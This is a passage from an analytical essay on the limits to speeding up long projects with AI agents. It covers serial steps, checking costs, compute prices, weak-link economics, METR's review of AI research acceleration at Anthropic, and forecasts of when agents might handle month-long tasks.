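Some steps can't start until the result of the previous step is known. To work out where a set of billiard balls will be after a hundred collisions, a computer generally has to calculate each collision before the next. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) describes many such problems, including the simulation of physical systems, and argues that adding more parallel computing doesn't solve them. Projects also include steps that have to wait. For example, a lawyer can't answer the other side's objections before they arrive, and adding more copies of the lawyer doesn't shorten the wait.

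A project can't take less time than its longest sequence of steps that must be done one after another. Suppose 490 hours of a 500-hour job can be done in parallel, but the other ten must be done in sequence. A thousand agents working at human speed would still need at least ten hours, and finishing sooner would require each agent to work faster.

Physical processes are harder to speed up. A trial that measures how many patients are alive two years after treatment takes at least two years. A container ship needs about a month from Shanghai to Rotterdam, however quickly an agent placed the order. Training an AI system also takes time, and extra chips shorten it less than proportionally, as OpenAI found when it trained a system to play Dota 2.

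Even office jobs often involve waiting for such processes. Someone planning a product launch has to wait for samples from the factory, and someone testing a new price has to wait for customers to react.

### Checking and rework

People also have to check what agents produce, and if the work fails the check, the agents have to try again. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, give a simple formula for the human time this takes. If a person spends time *t* instructing the AI and checking one attempt, and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the expected human time is *t*/*q*. With a 25% chance of success, for example, it takes four attempts on average. Adding the AI's own running time *a* gives the expected elapsed time:

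(*a* + *t*)/*q*

Suppose the insurance company's staff need 20 hours to check the new software, and half of all attempts pass. Each attempt takes 3.6 hours of agent time plus the 20-hour check, and the software needs two attempts on average, which take about 47 hours. The project now takes 187 hours instead of 144, and the speed-up falls from 3.5 to 2.7. At this success rate, an entire three-month job would take five hours only if each attempt, including the check, took two and a half hours.

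Two attempts may be too few, because the formula assumes that a failed attempt doesn't make the next one more likely to fail. In METR's data, an agent that failed a task usually failed it again. Staff can ask for repairs instead of a new attempt, but someone has to check the repairs too. Failures still seem common. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, in November 2026 Epoch gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

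People can save checking time by checking only the final result of a series of steps. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, a person needs 25 units of time for the first step of a job, 6 for the second and 8 for the third. The AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If the firm decides on each step separately, it should give the AI only the third, and the job takes 35.4 units. If the AI does all three steps and a person checks only the final result, the job takes 15.6 units. The total is lower even though the AI completes all three steps in only about one of every four attempts, because each check takes 4 units.

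The example assumes that checking three steps takes no longer than checking one, and it leaves out the AI's running time. The assumption about checking is reasonable for a short report. But in three months of work, an early mistake can be hard to see in the final result, so checking time probably grows with the length of the job.

An automatic check makes a much bigger difference, because failed attempts take no human time and many attempts can run at once. Suppose an agent needs three hours to attempt a job that takes a person 500 hours, and succeeds only one time in ten. If its failures are independent, 44 copies running at once have a 99% chance of producing at least one success in those three hours, which is 167 times faster than the person. Formal proofs in mathematics come closest to this, because people only have to check that the formal statement is the one they wanted proved.

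Most software has weaker checks than this, so companies have to decide how much their staff should read. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that its engineers should double their output, measured in completed code changes, within a year. By April 2026 the average developer submitted 2.1 times as many changes as in early 2025. The company produced 3.1 times as many changes but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the average reviewer's load doubled.

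The company coped mainly by leaving more of the reviewing to AI. The share of changes that an AI system reviewed rose from 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Yet the share of changes the company had to reverse did not rise. Perhaps people had been checking more than they needed to, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many faults and reveals little about how hard the code will be to maintain.

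Other evidence is mixed. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that agents' changes to popular open-source projects needed no more follow-up work per line than people's changes, though people may have given the agents easier tasks. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a 2025 study by DORA, a Google research programme, in which organisations that used more AI delivered more software but had less stable systems. That study can't show whether AI was the cause.

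*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can already take over all code review, which would remove this bottleneck. But it is a position paper with no new experiment. Agents would also need to catch mistakes that agents make, and in Anthropic's shop, the AI manager shared many of the blind spots of the AI shopkeeper it supervised. Even if the paper is right, most software firms are far from a hundredfold speed-up. The company that He and colleagues studied paid for unlimited AI use and cut back on human checks, and their main estimate is that AI raised each developer's output by 46%.

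### What the computing costs

A company can finish a job faster by running more agents at once, if it can afford them. The agents that translated Bun cost about $165,000 up to the merge, and the Navier–Stokes proof cost millions. Ordinary use costs much less, but spending on it is growing quickly. At the company with the doubling target, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, an AI programming tool, rose from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Output per developer rose only 1.7-fold over the same period, so the AI cost per code change rose more than tenfold.

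The price of any given ability falls fast, however. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of doctoral-level science for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

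The price of a given ability falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year once the ability is two years old. Epoch AI's earlier *how persistent is the inference cost burden* estimated a fall of roughly five- to tenfold a year. If the price of a job like Bun's translation fell 13-fold every year, the job would cost about $13,000 after one year and $1,000 after two. If the price fell fivefold a year, the job would cost about $33,000 and then $6,600.

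These estimates come from short questions with known answers, so they may not hold for long agent runs. Mira, a commenter on Roodman and Bye's article, expects the full cost of open-ended work to fall much more slowly, because it includes retries and paying someone to approve the result. Another commenter, Nils Lehr, points out that AI companies lose money, so investors may be subsidizing part of the price drop.

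Companies also tend to switch to better models rather than keep the savings as older ones get cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running the best models of the day rose between threefold and 18-fold a year. A firm that always wants the longest jobs done can therefore face rising bills even as the price of older abilities falls to almost nothing.

So far, cost hasn't held back the growth in time horizons much. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, recalculated the trend counting only tasks that agents completed for less than a set fraction of what a person would cost. The horizon still doubled about every three months, even with the strictest limits. This evidence is limited, because agents may mostly succeed on the tasks of each length that are cheap.

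A lower price lets a company make more attempts with an agent for the same money, though it doesn't make the agent faster. If the price falls 13-fold, 13 attempts cost what one did before. For an agent with a 10% chance of success per attempt, that raises the chance of at least one success to 75%, provided its failures are independent. Reaching 99% takes another 31 attempts.

In 2024, the best way to use an AI agent's extra time was often to make many short attempts. METR's RE-Bench gave agents and human experts the same seven machine-learning research problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the people, because the agents could test ideas more than ten times as fast. With eight hours the people were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high. People used the extra time to build on what they had learned, while the agents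 soon stopped improving.

The best agents now have less of this weakness. The agents that translated Bun kept fixing errors for 11 days until the code worked, and current models can run a simulated business for a year without losing track. Extra hours of agent work are now worth paying for on many jobs. But those hours still add to the time a job takes, so this progress makes longer jobs possible without making them faster.

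### The weakest link

Economists have a more general version of Amdahl's argument. Suppose a firm's output *Y* depends on two tasks, and the firm gets *Y*₁ of the first and *Y*₂ of the second. A common formula for combining them is

*Y* = (*Y*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + *Y*₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of the other. When σ is below 1, each task is a "weak link" that keeps total output finite even if the amount of the other is infinite. For example, a factory that can build only three designs gains little from having ten thousand.

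Suppose AI raises *Y*₁ from 1 to 100 while *Y*₂ stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, the formula becomes 1/(1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂) and output nearly doubles, which is exactly the speedup Amdahl's law gives when AI makes half of a job 100 times faster. If σ is 0.25, output rises by only 26%.

The lower figure comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which compares the work of more than 100,000 developers before and after they adopted AI tools. The paper estimates a σ of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it. The table shows the effect of using all three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

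| What the developers produced | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3-fold |
| Files changed | 3.9-fold |
| Saved sets of changes | 2.8-fold |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5-fold |
| Projects worked on | 1.5-fold |
| Published versions | 1.3-fold |

By Amdahl's law, if writing code were about a quarter of the work of publishing software, writing it 17.3 times faster would make publishing 1.3 times faster. But AI systems may write longer code than people do for the same purpose, and a team can put more into each version instead of publishing more often, so the gap between the first and last rows probably exaggerates the bottleneck. The researchers also found more new apps in four app stores but no increase in how much people used them, and faster programming can't remove the limit set by a shortage of users.

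*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) makes a related point about quality, modelling work in which a mistake in any one task can spoil the whole product. The theory is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. If a product needs ten tasks and each goes right 95% of the time, the product comes out right only 60% of the time. If AI then does nine of them almost perfectly but the tenth goes right half the time, the product comes out right only about half the time, and the firm is worse off than before.

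Weak links can also delay economic growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, simulated two futures for the American economy. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy improve like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last human tasks. Their evidence on past automation is shaky because they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call heroic.

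Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links. People who believe in weak links can still disagree about how long they will last. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and so expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considers. Even if growth is slow, the forecast for single jobs could still be right, because AI could do many kinds of office work a hundred times faster while other parts of the economy held back total output.

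### Can a firm redesign the job?

All these models can exaggerate the limits if they assume that people do nothing about the slow steps. When AI takes over one task, the people who did it can move to the next. In the two-task example with a σ of 0.25, output rises to 2.4 times its original level, instead of rising by 26%, if the firm can split its staff freely between the tasks. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) argues that the freed time also improves the quality of the remaining work. In EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling and so can prepare better for a difficult negotiation. The preparation improves the manager's work, though the negotiation may not end any sooner.

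A firm can also rearrange the steps or replace a slow one. The insurance company could have agents interview all the claims staff at once, then let the head of the department settle the remaining disagreements in a day. It could test each version automatically on thousands of old claims whose correct payment it already knows, so that staff check only a version that passes. Its lawyers could approve a list of conditions in advance. Agents could build a simulated copy of the bank's payment system from its technical documents, leaving only a short test on the real one.

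| Step | Without AI | Agents, same process | Agents, new process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling what the software has to do | 40 hours | 40 hours | 8 hours |
| Writing, testing and fixing (two attempts) | 360 hours | 7 hours | 7 hours |
| Checks by staff | – | 40 hours | 4 hours |
| Approvals | 30 hours | 30 hours | 6 hours |
| The bank's payment system | 70 hours | 70 hours | 4 hours |
| Total | 500 hours | 187 hours | 29 hours |
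| Speed-up | – | 2.7 | 17 |

Redesigning the process helps far more than making the agents faster would. But the new process still takes 29 hours, almost six times the five hours that a hundredfold speed-up would allow, and the approvals alone take more than five hours. The new process also works only if the company already has access to the bank's real system. If it has to apply for access, the 70-hour wait returns and limits the speed-up to about sevenfold, however good the simulation is.

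The company could get the approvals and the bank's permission before it gives the agents the job. The agents would then finish much sooner after starting, but someone would already have done the waiting. This saves time overall if the company can use the same preparation for many projects. For a single project, it mostly changes the point from which the time is measured.

Simulation works well here because the bank's system is software, and its documents describe how it should behave. For a new medicine, no simulation is accurate enough to replace the final trial. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, including six years of trials in patients. If AI did everything else instantly, development would be only 1.7 times faster. If simulations also replaced two years of trials, it would be 2.5 times faster.

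Researchers can sometimes shorten a trial, for instance by measuring patients' cholesterol after a few months instead of waiting years to count heart attacks. But the faster measure can fail to predict whether a drug helps patients. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib improved patients' cholesterol levels, but in a large trial more of the patients who took it died than of those who didn't, and the company stopped the trial in 2006.

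## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI research has slow steps, such as waiting for experiments to finish and deciding which idea to try next. How much AI systems can shorten this research matters for every other kind of work, because forecasts of when AI will do month-long jobs extrapolate from how fast models have been improving. The longest time horizon METR measures doubles about every 110 days, and that doubling time may shrink if today's models help developers build the next ones sooner.

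If the time horizon keeps doubling every 110 days, four doublings would take 440 days and lengthen a 40-hour horizon to 640 hours, almost four work months. If each doubling after the first took 10% less time than the one before, four doublings would take 378 days, and ten would take 716 days instead of 1,100. But the 110 days already include whatever help AI gave with recent models, so AI's help will shorten the doubling time only if that help keeps growing.

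Tom Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) splits the feedback loop into three steps. Better models do more of the research, that work adds to the total research effort, and the extra effort produces better models. If any step is weak, a large gain at the start of the loop can shrink to a small one by the end.

### From faster coding to better models

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside AI companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI speeds up AI development. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared software as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

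Thomas Kwa (2026), lead author on METR's first time-horizon paper, estimated how eight times as much code would affect researchers' output. If the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, all the standard economic models he tried imply that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output. But agents' code may well be wordier. Kwa gives the estimate as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

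Even when AI really does raise researchers' output, it speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The gain shrinks because engineering is only part of research, experiments also need computing power, and models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and data. The table shows the effect of each step on such a gain, using partly invented assumptions.

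| | Assumption | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | AI makes it 1.6 times as fast | 1.60 |
| Researchers' output | Engineering is 80% of their work | 1.43 |
| Discovery of better training methods | Computing for experiments stays the same, so progress grows only as output to the power 0.6 | 1.24 |
| Overall progress | Better methods bring 70% of it, and the rest continues at the old pace | 1.17 |

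### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. According to the passages Zvi Mowshowitz quotes from METR's report, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and staff numbers, internal documents and surveys, and about 15 interviews. It refused a few requests because the information was too sensitive. METR takes no payment for such work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

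METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it used to compare how many points a year Anthropic's models gained before and after October 2025. The later pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all its evidence, METR concluded that progress on clearly defined tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

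METR's result depends on which models it includes. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training between July and October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that adding other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

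METR then estimated, very tentatively, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast, AI's help alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast. For overall speed-ups of 1.3 and 3 times, the figures are 1.24 and 2.6. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Part of the reasoning, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted.

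Anthropic's staff report far larger gains. In informal polls in October, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR called these answers very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain is not the whole company's. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a February risk report, partly because the sample was small and people are poor judges of such gains. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial, for example, believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

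Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains how large even a fourfold gain would be. Taken literally, such a gain means that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its technical staff did everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. Redwood considered a gain of that size very unlikely.

Outsiders can't check the most important parts of METR's case. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the full report of about 100 pages, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The cuts include most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure and METR's analysis of what might slow progress down. Readers can see that the index rose faster, but they have to trust METR's explanation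 of why. Even full access might not settle the matter, because researchers at both METR and Anthropic are unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, and METR's team disagreed on some points.

Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others a roadmap. This motive is reasonable, though the company also had a commercial interest in secrecy.

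METR found that the public risk report published in August by Anthropic, its host, "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models of mid-July may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

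### Other reasons for a fast year

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have pointed to more ordinary causes: a one-time jump from a larger family of models, catching up with competitors, and more spending and computing power.

A one-time jump can look like a faster trend. Suppose a company's models normally gain 12 points a year, and a much larger model adds another 12. The company gains 24 points that year, twice its usual pace, but only 12 the next. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, was such a jump. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated from it that progress had become 1.86 to 4.28 times as fast, but a range that wide, based on one model, isn't enough to distinguish a jump from a trend. Mowshowitz thinks a single jump at Mythos could explain the public models, but that the later internal models rule it out. The internal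 models do make a single jump less likely, but three models over a few months are too few to rule it out.

AI progress can also speed up because companies find a better way to train models. Epoch AI found that, on three of its four measures, two straight lines described progress best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and one for other models. The switch to reasoning models brought a one-off jump and progress two to three times as fast. Better training methods can therefore double the pace of progress even if AI does none of the research.

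Catching up could explain some of Anthropic's gains, because a company that is behind can copy methods that others have already tested. METR's lower figure of 1.4 when it included other companies' models fits this explanation, and so do OpenAI's figures. According to iXBT, OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index shows progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only 17% faster than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, although OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily. This comparison may understate the speedup, because the two periods overlap and Epoch's estimate leaves out the slower years before reasoning models.

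The indexes may also measure different abilities. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suspects that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks, and that progress in mathematics has more influence on the top end of Epoch's. If so, the faster improvement in Anthropic's models might be mainly in programming and agent tasks. Todd thinks these tasks matter most for speeding up AI research, so he would still watch Anthropic's index most closely.

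METR most firmly rejects the explanation that the faster pace came from more computing power for training. That computing power has grown for years and helped produce the old pace, so its growth would have had to speed up to explain a faster one, and METR is confident that it did not. This also counts against a larger model family as the main cause, since larger models usually take more computing power to train. But if Anthropic gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, they could have tested more ideas without AI doing more of their work.

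METR names two further weaknesses in its estimate. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. The index also covers tasks whose results are easy to check. The next table lists what each explanation predicts.

| Main cause | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| One-time jump | Later models improve at the old pace, and models of the same size improve no faster than before |
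| Catching up | Anthropic slows down once it leads, and other companies don't speed up |
| More computing | Models trained with the same amount of computing improve no faster than before |
| Help from AI | Models trained with the same amount of computing improve faster, most of all where agents do the most work |

Companies could publish some of these data without revealing their methods. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has released figures on how the perplexity of its models has improved during pretraining, and that it has asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text, so a lower figure is better. If companies also disclosed how much computing each model took, outsiders could see whether training methods were improving faster, but not whether people or AI had found the improvements.

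A company could answer that question more directly by limiting randomly chosen research projects to last year's models for three months. But researchers would probably resist, as the programmers did in METR's second trial, and the company would fall behind its competitors if the agents were as useful as its staff believe.

### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI reported that until June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. According to the November report, agent use per researcher rose from 0.5 agent-workdays a day in May to 5.7 in October. By mid-October, more than a tenth of researchers had at least 16 agents running at once.

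These figures measure running time, which can increase without producing useful results. As eWeek points out, 3.1 agent-workdays are 24.8 hours of agents running, often in parallel. An agent that spends a night on a failed approach adds as much to the total as one that spends the night solving a problem. In October, agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they attempted without help.

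The number of experiments is a closer measure of research output. In August, experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. Use of Codex, its programming agent, rose over the same period, but OpenAI also had much more computing power by then, which lets researchers run more experiments even without agents. Some of the additional experiments may also be poor ones, if agents make experiments so easy to start that researchers think less about which are worth running.

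OpenAI warned in September that "the overall pace of progress likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics". It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main obstacles. Computing power may become another.

A survey of 101 members of OpenAI's research staff suggests a smaller gain than the running times do. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. This suggests that 60% of the team with agents would produce as much as the full team without them. If output is proportional to team size, agents would make each person about 1.7 times as productive, far below the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's polls. The question was hypothetical, though, and respondents may not know what they would lose.

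People also still supply most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) gives the answers of several research teams about two recent models:

| Team | GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-6.2 Astra (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | All the main ideas came from people | Researchers developed some ideas in conversation with Codex |
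| Later training and safety monitoring | All the ideas they named came from people | All the ideas they named came from people |

One pretraining researcher credited Codex with key insights into GPT-6.2 Astra. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. These are small contributions, but they came within about two months of a model for which the same team credited Codex with none. In OpenAI's records from September, high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what agents wrote, which is consistent with the small contributions described in the interviews.

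Agents also do poorly when they have to direct the research themselves. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which Princeton researchers and colleagues gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars of computing and six days. The original papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or made-up data. When criticized, they mostly added caveats instead of changing course, and they stopped with more than half their budget unspent. The test covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach.

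### Could computing hold AI research back?

An AI company's agents may eventually produce more ideas than it has chips to test. Davidson thinks METR's result already rules out the strongest version of this argument, since more research labour seems to have roughly doubled the pace without being held back by a shortage of computing power. He still finds it plausible that computing will become a bottleneck later.

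Suppose, in the economists' formula for weak links, that research labour and computing for experiments matter equally and that computing grows no faster than before. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.25, even unlimited labour could make research only 1.26 times as fast. METR's central estimates imply that AI's help made progress 1.8 times as fast, which is above that limit. The low end of METR's range implies 1.24 times, which is just within it, so whether σ could be this low depends on where in the range the true figure lies.

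If σ is 0.5, the pace can at most double. To reach a speed-up of 1.8, AI would have had to multiply research labour by nine, and an unlimited further supply would raise the speed-up only to 2. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that view because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the 11 weeks.

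## When might AI do months of work in hours?

The longest time horizon in METR's tests is about 40 hours, and a work month is 167 hours. If the doubling time *D* stays the same, the time it takes to reach any target is

time = *D* × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

Going from a 40-hour horizon to a one-month horizon (167 hours of work) takes 2.06 doublings. At the present doubling time of 110 days, that is a little over seven months. Counting from September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out, an agent would reach a one-month horizon in April 2027. If the doubling time went back to seven months, its average from 2019 to 2025, an agent would get there in November 2027.

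These dates are for self-contained test tasks and a 50% chance of success. The table repeats the calculation for an 80% chance and for the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give to agents, including one based on Naam's estimate of 16 minutes.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests, 50% success: 40 hours | 2.1 | April 2027 | November 2027 |
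| METR's tests, 80% success: about 8 hours | 4.4 | January 2028 | April 2029 |
| OpenAI's own tasks, 50% success: 2 hours 13 minutes | 6.2 | August 2028 | June 2030 |
| OpenAI's own tasks, 80% success: 16 minutes | 9.3 | July 2029 | March 2032 |

In the faster column, changing the starting point moves the date by 27 months. Changing the doubling time moves it by more than that only in the last row. So people who agree about the trend can still disagree about the date by two years because they have different tasks or standards in mind.

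The lower rows also assume that agents improve as fast on real work as on tests. At OpenAI, the 50% horizon has been doubling about every five months. At that rate, it would reach a month of work in May 2029. The 80% horizon has grown so slowly that the same calculation gives a date in the 2040s, but that date is too sensitive to small errors to be meaningful.

The starting point is uncertain even on a single test. Lee quotes a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which spans 3.7 doublings, or 13 months at the present pace. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses another set of programming tasks, gives the same model 38 hours instead of METR's 12, with a doubling time of 4.8 months. That trend would reach a work month in December 2026. A language model estimated how long those tasks take humans, so the early date may reflect those estimates more than the agents' abilities.

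These dates are only about task length. They don't show how soon the results would be good enough to use, and other kinds of work may be years behind software.

### How the forecasts of 2025 have done

Kwa and colleagues made the same kind of calculation in 2025, when the best horizon was under two hours. Their central estimate for a one-month horizon was mid-2029. The paper's introduction gives a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031, but its discussion ends the range in mid-2030. To get such ranges, they randomly changed their data 10,000 times for each source of error and measured how far the date moved. For instance, they resampled the tasks or multiplied every human completion time by a random factor.

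The ranges therefore cover measurement error, but not the chance that the trend changes or that test results don't carry over to real work. Kwa and colleagues thought those possibilities accounted for most of their uncertainty. They also noted that the models of 2024 and 2025 had improved faster than the long-run trend. If that continued, a one-month horizon would likely arrive in 2027 or even late 2026, but they had little confidence in a trend based on seven models.

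So far, the faster trend has predicted progress better than the long-run trend. On the long-run trend, o3's horizon of 110 minutes would have grown to about ten hours by September 2026, a quarter of what GPT-6 Astra reached. In early 2026, a METR researcher forecast the year's progress, then found within about a month that the forecasts were too conservative. The researcher's post, *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, explains that the old trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year.

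If an agent reaches a one-month horizon next spring, METR's central estimate will have been about two years too late for test tasks. The estimate may still be about right for real software work, since the dates for 50% success on OpenAI's own tasks (August 2028 to June 2030) fall within METR's range.

The scenario *AI 2027*, from the same spring, projected that the horizon would grow faster than exponentially. A commenter replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, read its fast line as an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes at that point, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in the spring of 2026, only a few months late. But the scenario's line kept getting steeper, and by late 2026 it had reached tasks that take people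 months, while the best agents' 80% horizon was probably still about a working day.

On other measures, events have kept up with the scenario or overtaken it. Todd (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026) points out that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Some of the scenario's writers, who work at a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, have also graded it. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put the real pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

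### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project maintains a computer model that simulates AI development, including how AI contributes to its own development. For most of 2026, its main milestone was the Automated Coder, an AI system good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

The first version of the model used METR's time horizons. Each forecaster chose how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the model estimated when companies would have enough computing power, adjusted for better training methods, to reach it. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from three years to one year, both at 80% success, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A threefold change is 1.6 doublings, so at the four-month doubling time he assumed, this judgement brought the date forward by about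 six months. He had also shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 after METR published new data.

By August the group had come to see the time horizon as a weak basis for this forecast. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially, and the forecast date depends heavily on the answer.

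The replacement they preferred was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the simple version of the method assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate:

time = *D* × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

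The present uplift is the weak point in this estimate because the evidence for it conflicts so much. METR's second trial with programmers gave an uplift of about 1.04 at the low end, and METR thought its own figures were too low. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 moves the date to April 2030. Starting from 4, with the 3.5-month doubling time that the staff surveys imply, moves it to May 2027.

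The full model can also use the time horizon or AI companies' revenue in place of uplift, and Lifland and colleagues were encouraged that all three measures gave similar dates. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the same people chose the settings for all three, and the rest of the model doesn't change. The table shows Lifland and colleagues' median dates for an Automated Coder.

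| | Start of 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 10% chance of arriving after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The last column, also from August, shows that the model alone does little to narrow down when the milestone will come. Three people who built it together and saw the same evidence disagreed by 40 years about how late the milestone might plausibly come.

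### The November forecast

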